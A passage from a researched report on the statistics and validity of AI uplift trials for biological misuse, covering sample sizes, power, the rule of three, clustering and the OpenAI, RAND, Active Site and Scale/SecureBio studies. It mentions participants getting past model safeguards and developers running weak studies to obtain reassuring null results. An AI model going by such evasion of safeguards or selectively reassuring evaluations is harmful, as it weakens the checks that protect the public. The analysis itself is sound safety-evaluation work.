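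That verdict depends on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Researchers use it because 20 tests of a useless tool will, on average, produce one P value below 0.05. OpenAI used five measures on five tasks in two groups, so if it counted all 50 combinations, each needed a P value below 0.001. With 25 people on each side, that stricter threshold would raise the smallest difference the study could detect 80% of the time from about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone.

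The psychologist Marcus objected that this correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The objection is a good one, and OpenAI itself noted that most statistical methods guard against false alarms, although a missed danger could do far more harm. But OpenAI listed five measures without naming a main one, and the obvious test is easier to pick out once the results are in. Choosing a main measure beforehand, as the Active Site team did, would have left little to argue about.

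Marcus also pointed to a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, five high scores would split at least this unevenly in favour of the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI and 10% succeed with it. In groups of 100, that means about five successes against ten, and chance could easily create or erase such a gap. For 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

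**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the AI. A two-sided test detects a change in either direction, and the 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or 432. The table uses a slightly more exact version, which gives 435.

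| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The invented example with 100 million users used a rise from 1% to 3%. A trial needs about ten times as many people to detect a doubling of the baseline rate each time that rate falls tenfold. This is a problem for research on catastrophic misuse, where success without AI should be very rare.

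A trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million at the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, although the true figure would be lower because many costs are fixed. Risk also limits sample size. OpenAI deliberately kept its sample small because every run of its study exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats.

Comparing average scores usually takes fewer people than counting rare successes, because a score distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. But very small groups still often miss real differences, even large ones. For simulated comparisons of two averages that truly differed by one standard deviation, a large effect, *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports power of 0.78 with 16 observations per group, 0.46 with eight and 0.22 with four, the number of teams in RAND's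 control group.

### How the Active Site trial lost its power

A carefully planned study can still have too little power, because the power calculation depends on a guess about the baseline rate. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core laboratory tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that gap with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. They recruited enough people, but only 6.6% of the control group completed the tasks.

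At that baseline rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. (The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups.) The improvement in the original plan was an odds ratio of about 2.9, so the trial still had a fair chance of detecting an effect that large, but it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

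Expert advice and pilot tests had made the tasks look easier than they were. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, which makes sense because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the baseline rate. If two of ten people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

Anthropic's laboratory pilot had eight participants, and its control group did very well. If the pilot had four people in each group and counted how many completed a task, a significant result would have required all four people with Claude to succeed and all four without it to fail. Because the control group did well, no result could then have shown a significant benefit. The pilot was more useful as a rough check on how well people do without Claude. Anthropic took the control group's success as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have suggested.

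A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US was barely larger. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a final split at least this favourable to it half the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

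### Finding no effect and ruling one out

A nonsignificant result is compatible with every effect inside its confidence interval. The Active Site trial's interval for the core tasks excluded a fivefold improvement but not a doubling. Researchers can claim that a trial has ruled out a dangerous effect only if they state how large a dangerous effect would be and show that the whole interval lies below that size.

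Neither of the 2024 studies did this. OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. Some readers concluded more than the data supported, as in the forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies' conclusions might be overstated, and that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants.

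The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. RAND's interval includes gains of up to 0.8 points on its nine-point scale, and OpenAI's estimates were 0.88 and 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The scales and tasks differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they do not contradict each other.

Neither study could settle the question for later models, however many people took part. In December 2025, RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security.

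### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. Suppose AI had truly raised the success rate in the Active Site trial from 6.6% to 12%. On average, about nine of the 77 people with AI would have finished. But with five finishers in the control group, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 of them (16.9%) had finished. A significant result would therefore have shown a gain of at least ten percentage points, when the true gain was less than six.

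In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. If the true effect is only as large as the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), power is 17%. By their method, a significant estimate would then be about 2.5 times the true effect on average.

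Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. One study of 2,972 participants reported that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Known influences on the sex of babies mostly change that likelihood by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 6% of the time. Those significant results would overstate the difference about eightfold on average, and 19% of them would point in the wrong direction.

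Selecting significant results causes only part of the exaggeration. The ratio ignores the direction of each estimate, so large errors in the wrong direction also increase it. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example with 10% power in which the ratio is about 3.5 for significant results and 1.4 for all results. The calculation also requires a guess about the true effect, which the study was supposed to estimate. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical, although the 2014 paper recommended them both before and after collecting data. They are still a useful warning about dramatic results from tiny trials.

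Low power makes it more likely that a significant result is a false alarm, too. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula, where R is the odds, before the study, that the effect exists:

**share of significant results that are real = power × R / (power × R + significance level)**

If one in five of the effects that researchers test is real, 80% of results significant at the 5% level would reflect real effects in studies with 80% power, but only 50% would in studies with 20% power. For AI uplift, the size of the effect usually matters more than whether there is one, since a capable model is unlikely to make exactly no difference.

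Studies with low statistical power are common in other fields. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) found a median power of 21% across 730 neuroscience studies. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same studies and found that power varied greatly between subfields, so a single median describes them poorly.

Large replication projects in psychology showed the consequences. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, an international group of researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97% had significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large on average. Some researchers blamed the difficulty of copying the original studies, or repeats that missed real effects, according to the blog Replication Index. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 findings with thousands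 of participants for each, and only 15 held up. With samples that large, missed effects are a less plausible explanation.

These failures don't carry over directly to AI trials that researchers register in advance and publish whatever the result. This exaggeration comes mostly from selection, because journals and readers pay attention to significant results and ignore the rest. Gelman (2017), in *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis*, compares it to the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to overpay, and points out that it affects randomised experiments too. Without this selection, a small trial's estimate of the difference between two groups is very uncertain but not too high on average. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure and published a null result, so there is no reason to think their estimate for that measure is inflated.

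Results can still be reported selectively in other ways. A commentator may quote the one striking comparison out of ten. Researchers may also keep some trials private, as the uplift researchers whom RAND interviewed expected to do with three of their 16 studies. The public record could even understate uplift if developers published only reassuring trials. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a null result, and the easiest way to get one is to run a weak study.

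### When nobody succeeds

A study in which nobody succeeds can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is close to 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

**upper 95% limit on the rate, after no successes = 3 / number of people**

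If none of the 77 people with AI in the Active Site trial had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3.9%. In the invented release example, 20 people a year get past the safeguards. At a 3.9% success rate, they would cause an average of 0.78 catastrophes a year, which a trial with no successes could not rule out.

The rule is rough for very small groups. None of the 11 RAND teams with AI produced a plan that the judges rated satisfactory. By an exact calculation, that result is compatible with a true rate of satisfactory plans of up to 24% for similar teams.

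Log analysis is much better than a small study at detecting rare misuse. If a developer's classifier finds no misuse in a random sample of a million conversations, the rate is probably no higher than 3 per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations could still have up to 300 cases a day. This limit holds only if the classifier catches all misuse. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 per million.

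Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people with AI as a starting point for studies aiming to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one success. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

### A few exceptional users

An average can hide the people who matter most. Suppose one user in 100 would certainly fail without AI and certainly succeed with it, while AI makes no difference to the others. The average success rate would rise by one percentage point. A group of 77 would have a 54% chance of including at least one such person, and if it included one, the extra success would look like luck.

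An average score doesn't show how a gain is spread across people. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average. That could mean that every expert improved by 0.88, or that one in five improved by 4.4 and the rest not at all. The second possibility is much more worrying if only an excellent plan is dangerous. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. More experts did so with GPT-4, but the increase was not statistically significant, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison.

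Researchers can test whether AI helps some groups of people more than others. Hong and colleagues did this for growing cells, the core task with the most successes, and found no clear sign that the effect of AI depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. This is weak reassurance, because comparing the effect between two halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as estimating the overall effect with the same precision. The result also gives a developer no information about kinds of people who were not in the trial.

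### More answers from the same people

Researchers sometimes try to make up for a small group by giving each person many tasks. This helps less than it seems because one person's answers are correlated, as are one contestant's attempts in a red-team competition, and the same formula applies. If 10 people give 50 answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, their 500 answers carry about as much information as 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or 32, independent answers. The table shows how this number changes when the 500 answers come from more people.

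| People | Answers from each | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 32 |
| 20 | 25 | 61 |
| 50 | 10 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

Asking the same 10 people a thousand questions each would raise the total only from 32 to 33. These figures apply when some people have AI and others don't. If each person answers some questions with AI and some without, differences in general ability between people largely cancel out.

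Statisticians call this clustering, and it weakens one of Marcus's arguments about the OpenAI study. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so, as with the laboratory steps in the Active Site trial, having a few stronger participants could have put one group ahead every time.

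### What small studies do well

Small studies can detect very large effects. The planning trial before the release of Claude Opus 4 had at most ten people in each group, but the groups' ranges did not overlap. The range without AI ended at 38%, and the range with Opus 4 began at 50%. This is good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, although the size of the benefit was very uncertain. A developer should therefore take a large effect in a small trial seriously, even if the estimate is probably too high, and be much less reassured by a null result.

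Watching a few people closely can also reveal how AI helps or hinders them, even without a significance test. When Romero-Severson and colleagues were designing their pilot, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, which seemed to fix the problem, but its long answers slowed people down. They suggest that refusing to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment might be a useful safeguard.

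RAND's chat logs show that one of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The null result may therefore reflect that model's safeguards as much as its knowledge, and a developer worried about people who can defeat safeguards should not rely on it. Testing more teams with the same model would have made the estimate more precise, but it still would not have measured how much the model helps those people.

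Pilots are also a cheap way to find faults in a study's design. The Los Alamos pilot showed that its task was too easy, since most of the control group eventually finished it. The researchers recommend making such tasks harder with time limits or incomplete supplies, and dividing them into separate stages so that people who fail early can still attempt the rest.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed description of what participants do at each step. They add that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. That is true of much research, but a developer choosing whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, needs to know whether the effect is likely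 to exceed some limit. The researchers accept that a larger study is more powerful, other things being equal. They propose that a consortium run one or more large experiments to find exactly which steps AI helps people with, then turn those steps into tests that developers can repeat on each new model.

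## Whether volunteers and test tasks can stand in for real misusers

A larger sample reduces chance error, but it can't correct for studying the wrong people or the wrong task. If the Active Site trial had recruited 15,300 people instead of 153, its confidence intervals would have been about ten times narrower. But if its volunteers gained half as much from AI as real misusers would, those intervals would still have been centered near half the true uplift.

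Every test task is a substitute for something researchers can't observe directly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Success on this test is not direct evidence that the model can help somebody whose own experiment has failed. That broader claim can be false even if the test is well designed and its result is correct.

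Paskov and colleagues identified nine such challenges in interviews with uplift researchers. The challenges concern who takes part, what participants do, what the control group has access to, and how the model changes during and after a study.

### Who takes part

Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives are different. Active Site advertised for participants at universities in the Boston area, on social media and at community events. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. An attacker might care far more about succeeding, or might give up after a bad week without pay as a reason to continue.

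Real misusers' greater determination could bias the estimate in either direction. It should raise the success rate both with and without AI, so the gap between the two could grow or shrink. Suppose 5% of volunteers succeed without AI and 10% with it, a gain of 5 percentage points. The trial understates the gain for determined people if their rates would be 20% and 40%, and overstates it if they would be 40% and 42%.

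Even when the right people exist and are willing to take part, they may cost too much. One interviewee wanted to study how AI affects legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Students may gain more from AI than lawyers do because they know less, or gain less because they can't spot a bad answer.

The likely direction of the bias is clearer for skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for somebody who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial therefore underestimates uplift if its volunteers use AI less well than the misusers of concern. Active Site gave its volunteers four hours of training, which probably put them ahead of complete beginners and behind committed attackers. Hong and colleagues report that these volunteers' total AI use over the eight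 weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

### What they do

Participants in a trial have to attempt the task the researchers chose. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried that its simulated networks were too unlike real ones, and asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another interviewee pointed out that researchers have to restrict a misuse scenario to one pathway to study it, and that finding no uplift there doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Real attackers can choose whichever pathway the AI helps with most, so a null result on one may understate the uplift available to them.

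Another problem is that test tasks can leave out parts of the project. Active Site's volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory stocked with supplies, so they never had to build a laboratory or obtain materials. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks.

These omissions can bias the difference in success rates and the ratio between them in opposite directions. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at the laboratory stage from 10% to 20%. A real project has three further stages, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%.

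| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stage only | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Whole project | 1.25% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 3.5 |

A trial of the laboratory stage would overstate the gain in percentage points, which the release formula uses, and understate the ratio. If AI made no difference to the other stages, the trial would get the ratio right but overstate the gain by a factor of eight.

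Active Site's rules also banned participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, whereas an attacker could spend evenings asking the AI what had gone wrong that day. Active Site made conditions very challenging to test whether AI could help novices overcome them. Such conditions leave plenty of room for AI to help, unless they are so hard that almost everyone fails with or without it.

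### What the control group has

Uplift depends on what people would use instead of the AI. In the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, some control groups had basic internet search, while others had specialised software or access to human experts. One interviewee noted that programmers already had automatic code completion before AI assistants such as Copilot, so a study that denied its control group code completion would exaggerate what the assistant added.

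A control group with no AI is now rather artificial, since ordinary search engines show AI-written summaries, which Active Site had to block. A misuser who can't get a new model could use an older one or download an open-weight one, so comparing the new model with the internet alone tends to overstate the effect of releasing it.

Giving the control group the best AI already available would fix this, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and three successive models raise the rate to 8%, 11% and 14%. Each model adds only three percentage points over the one before, but together they nearly triple the success rate. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A developer therefore needs to know both how much risk the new model adds beyond existing ones and how much AI has raised the risk overall.

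Active Site also cut participants off from human help. It blocked email and messaging, and both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them. This kept outside help from confounding the comparison, but a real novice could ask strangers for advice. If AI partly replaces that advice, the trial overstated the uplift.

Cheating has the opposite effect. One interviewee expected it to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. If the AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, cheating shrinks the measured gain in a simple way:

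**measured gain = true gain × (share of the AI group who use it − share of the control group who use it)**

If people in the control group use AI, the trial underestimates how much AI helps. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI for help with the study, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions. Even if all four had received AI's full benefit, a true gain of 10 percentage points would have been measured as about 9.5. If a fifth of the group had used AI and benefited fully, the same gain would have been measured as 8 points. Tips that pass from the AI group to the control group also make the estimate too low, and Active Site reduced this risk by having the groups work in separate spaces.

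Participants also know whether they have AI. Those who have it may work harder because they expect to do well, while those in the control group may lose heart and try less. The extra effort is arguably part of the uplift, because a real misuser would also know they had AI. But discouragement in the control group makes the AI seem more useful than it is.

### How the model changes

Unlike the treatment in most experiments, an AI model can change partway through a study, because the company can update it at any time without announcing it. One interviewee had planned a study around models that could run code, then noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model", and no longer had access to the earlier version. With new refusals, the measured uplift underestimates how much the model could help a misuser who defeats the safeguards.

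If every participant gets an update on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product, as in the Active Site trial. If people take part at different times, some may complete the whole study with the old version and others with the new one, in which case the average describes neither version.

Models also change after a study ends, and a trial is much harder to repeat than a benchmark. One interviewee described reviewers asking why the researchers hadn't tried another model, which would have meant recruiting new participants. Users get better with practice, too. Another interviewee said people often confuse how well users do now with how well they could do a few years after launch.

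Outsiders often can't judge these biases because developers leave out basic details. One interviewee complained that the reports published with new models may not reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

### Large gains on a computer

Realism matters a great deal in practice. Two studies from 2025 used similar models and similar people but got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that AI made novices several times more accurate. It used eight sets of difficult biosecurity-related tasks done "in silico" (on a computer), with time limits from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

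All 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came mainly from fields such as English, film and psychology, and answered questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task involving coding or design.

Assignment was only partly random. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 to work with or without AI, while the ten alternated, doing one question with AI and the next without it. Alternating cancels out most differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. The participants picked their own questions, but were told to favour whichever set had the fewest finished. Someone who knew that AI came next could still have chosen a question to suit it.

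After adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. The 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio too, since multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. At a baseline of 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracy between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high with AI.

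| Task | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design exercise, where the control group did slightly better but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. The researchers think this removed much of the AI's advantage, which is plausible given how well the control group did. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part.

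AI models working alone often beat novices who had AI. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice who had copied the model's answers would have done better. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. On such questions, the study therefore understates what a misuser could gain by trusting the model more.

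The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on more open-ended tasks. The evidence is weak, though, because a few participants had found the exam's questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most sets. The evidence that AI helped the novices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them as good as experts.

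Ten people alternated, answering a total of 206 questions from six of the eight sets. Because answers from the same person are correlated, the study can't show much about how widely novices differ.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely limit dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure comes from what participants wrote about their work, and some may have had problems they didn't mention. Many of the questions may also have looked like ordinary research, which a safeguard should allow.

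### Why the laboratory gain was so small

The choice of model can't explain much of the gap between the two studies. Participants in both had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer study and only 11% of that study's participants used it. If newer models had caused the gap, the laboratory trial should have shown the larger gain.

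Differences in measurement explain some of the gap between the laboratory and computer studies. The main laboratory result counted only people who completed three tasks, while the computer study gave credit for each question. But the gap remains for individual tasks. The pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task had a range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which barely overlaps with the computer study's 2.4 to 5.3 times.

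A ratio of success rates can also look small because the control group did well. More than half of the laboratory control group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have doubled that rate. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and for growing cells it was about 1.8, still well below 4.16. AI had plenty of room to help on the harder laboratory tasks but made little difference.

Participants' skill may have contributed. Some people in the computer study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, whereas Active Site recruited from the general public. Subgroup comparisons in the Active Site trial did not clearly support this explanation, but they were too imprecise to rule it out.

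This leaves the task itself as the most likely main cause. An AI can directly supply the answer to a test question, and 80.5% of the assisted novices in the computer study asked it for direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better from a demonstration than from text, which would fit both groups' preference for YouTube. But neither study randomly assigned people to work on a computer or in a laboratory, so this explanation remains an inference.

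### Bad advice or unskilled hands

If novices lacked only hands-on skill, better models would help them only a little. METR (2026), in its account of the Active Site trial, listed searching hundreds of pages of records for wrong AI advice as one challenge for future studies. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, did this search for the DNA assembly task. Participants in that task had to choose the right components and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work, and they could make these choices entirely on a computer.

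The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right components, but many of them had requested several components, of which only some were right. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the count made it look as though most had a good plan and then failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt.

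| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 had a workable plan. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with a success rate of 21% under the original count.

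Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on the hands-on success rate, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. If the other 31 people would all have failed even with a good plan, the rate would be 20%. But if all 60 had received correct plans and succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group. That is twice the actual 16% and well above the control group's 18%. Under this generous assumption, better advice could have turned a null result on this task into a substantial uplift.

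A bad plan doesn't always mean the AI gave bad advice. In the transcripts, the models were often wrong, but they also handled vague or incomplete prompts poorly, and some participants may have ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the control group, so we can't tell from their counts whether people with AI planned better or worse than people without it. The counts do show that a large share of the failures happened before hands-on skill could matter.

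This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models. A novice needs practice to get better with laboratory equipment, but can get a better plan as soon as a better model comes out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poor prompts better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra at interpreting raw experimental data, though the models still fall short on some of its 100 routine tasks. The 2025 trial therefore probably underestimates what novices could do with current models. Tests of models alone can't show by how much, because a novice still has to ask for the advice and carry it out.

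Hands-on skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic manual techniques, not the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think a person can learn the techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the judgement takes years. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the US in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition.

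Most of those students had teachers, so their numbers don't show what somebody could learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point, and it supports Jia and colleagues only in part. Most of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

### Novices or trained people

Both studies recruited novices, but trained people may be the greater concern. They know what to ask an AI, they can recognise more of its mistakes, and they may already have access to a laboratory. Some past attackers had this kind of background. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory.

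Trained people would probably also benefit sooner, because somebody who lacks one or two pieces of knowledge needs much less from a model than a beginner does. By the time a trial shows that novices can complete a whole project with AI, people with some training may have been able to do so for months or years. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards could be too late.

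There is little direct evidence that trained people gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy scores more than three times as much as students', but both estimates were uncertain. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required greater expertise. This fits the idea that training helps people catch errors, but the study included no novices for comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83.1% of novices with AI also tried to verify its output at some point.

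World-leading experts may gain less than people with moderate training, because they already know most of what a model could provide. People with a science degree but no specialist experience, who fall within Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, could gain the most. Active Site's two-week limit on laboratory experience would have excluded many of them.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which trained biologists do laboratory work with and without AI, although this may be the most important case to test. Such a trial would face the problems of recruitment and oversight that METR describes, and experts also differ from each other far more than novices do. A researcher with three years of experience growing cells and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts but would start from very different baselines. Because of this variation, a trial that simply divides participants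 into two groups needs more of them, and experts are already hard to find. Existing studies therefore test experts on paper and novices in the laboratory.

The best argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass harm, in a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology. On average, about 300 of the people who would try have no such doctorate, and 0.2 have one. AI would have to raise each expert's chance of success about 1,500 times as much as each novice's to add the same expected number of successes. For example, a gain of 0.01 percentage points for novices would match a gain of 15 points for experts.

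This calculation assumes that training has no effect on the desire or opportunity to cause harm, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that novices gain at least a little, because their numbers would make no difference if one essential step remained completely beyond them. But a trial would need many thousands of participants to distinguish a gain of 0.01 points from zero, so a null result with 153 novices can't establish that developers should worry more about experts.

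## Where small studies and field evidence have measured the same thing

One way to check a small study is to compare its result with what researchers found when they measured the same thing at scale or in ordinary life. This is more direct than arguing about whether the study was realistic, which rarely settles the question because almost any difference between a test and the world could raise or lower the result. Few of these comparisons exist for AI, and the best-measured precedent comes from another field.

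### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a change in how somebody presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that removes no options and barely changes the financial incentives. After academic studies reported promising effects, governments set up "nudge units" to apply and test the idea. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering about 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the US. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

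DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. In their earlier working paper, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), the median nudge published in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points 80% of the time. The median nudge run by the units had 10,006 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points equally often.

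If a nudge's true effect were 1.4 points, the median study in the journals could reach significance only if its estimate were at least three times that size. The working paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials that had no significant finding. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, so nobody could leave out the disappointing ones.

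The working paper concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap, but the published version lowered that share to 70%, so the exact figure depends on the statistical model. The nudges also differed in ways that matter. Academics used more face-to-face contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails and had less freedom in designing their nudges. But the large trials in the journals found effects of about one point, close to the government average. This suggests that small trials and selective publication were the main problem, and that large enough academic trials could predict results at scale.

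Forecasters, like the journals' readers, overestimated the effect of nudges. Their median guess for the government trials was 4 points, although people who worked on nudges for a living guessed 1.95. Biosecurity experts similarly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the Active Site trial.

### AI-written phishing emails

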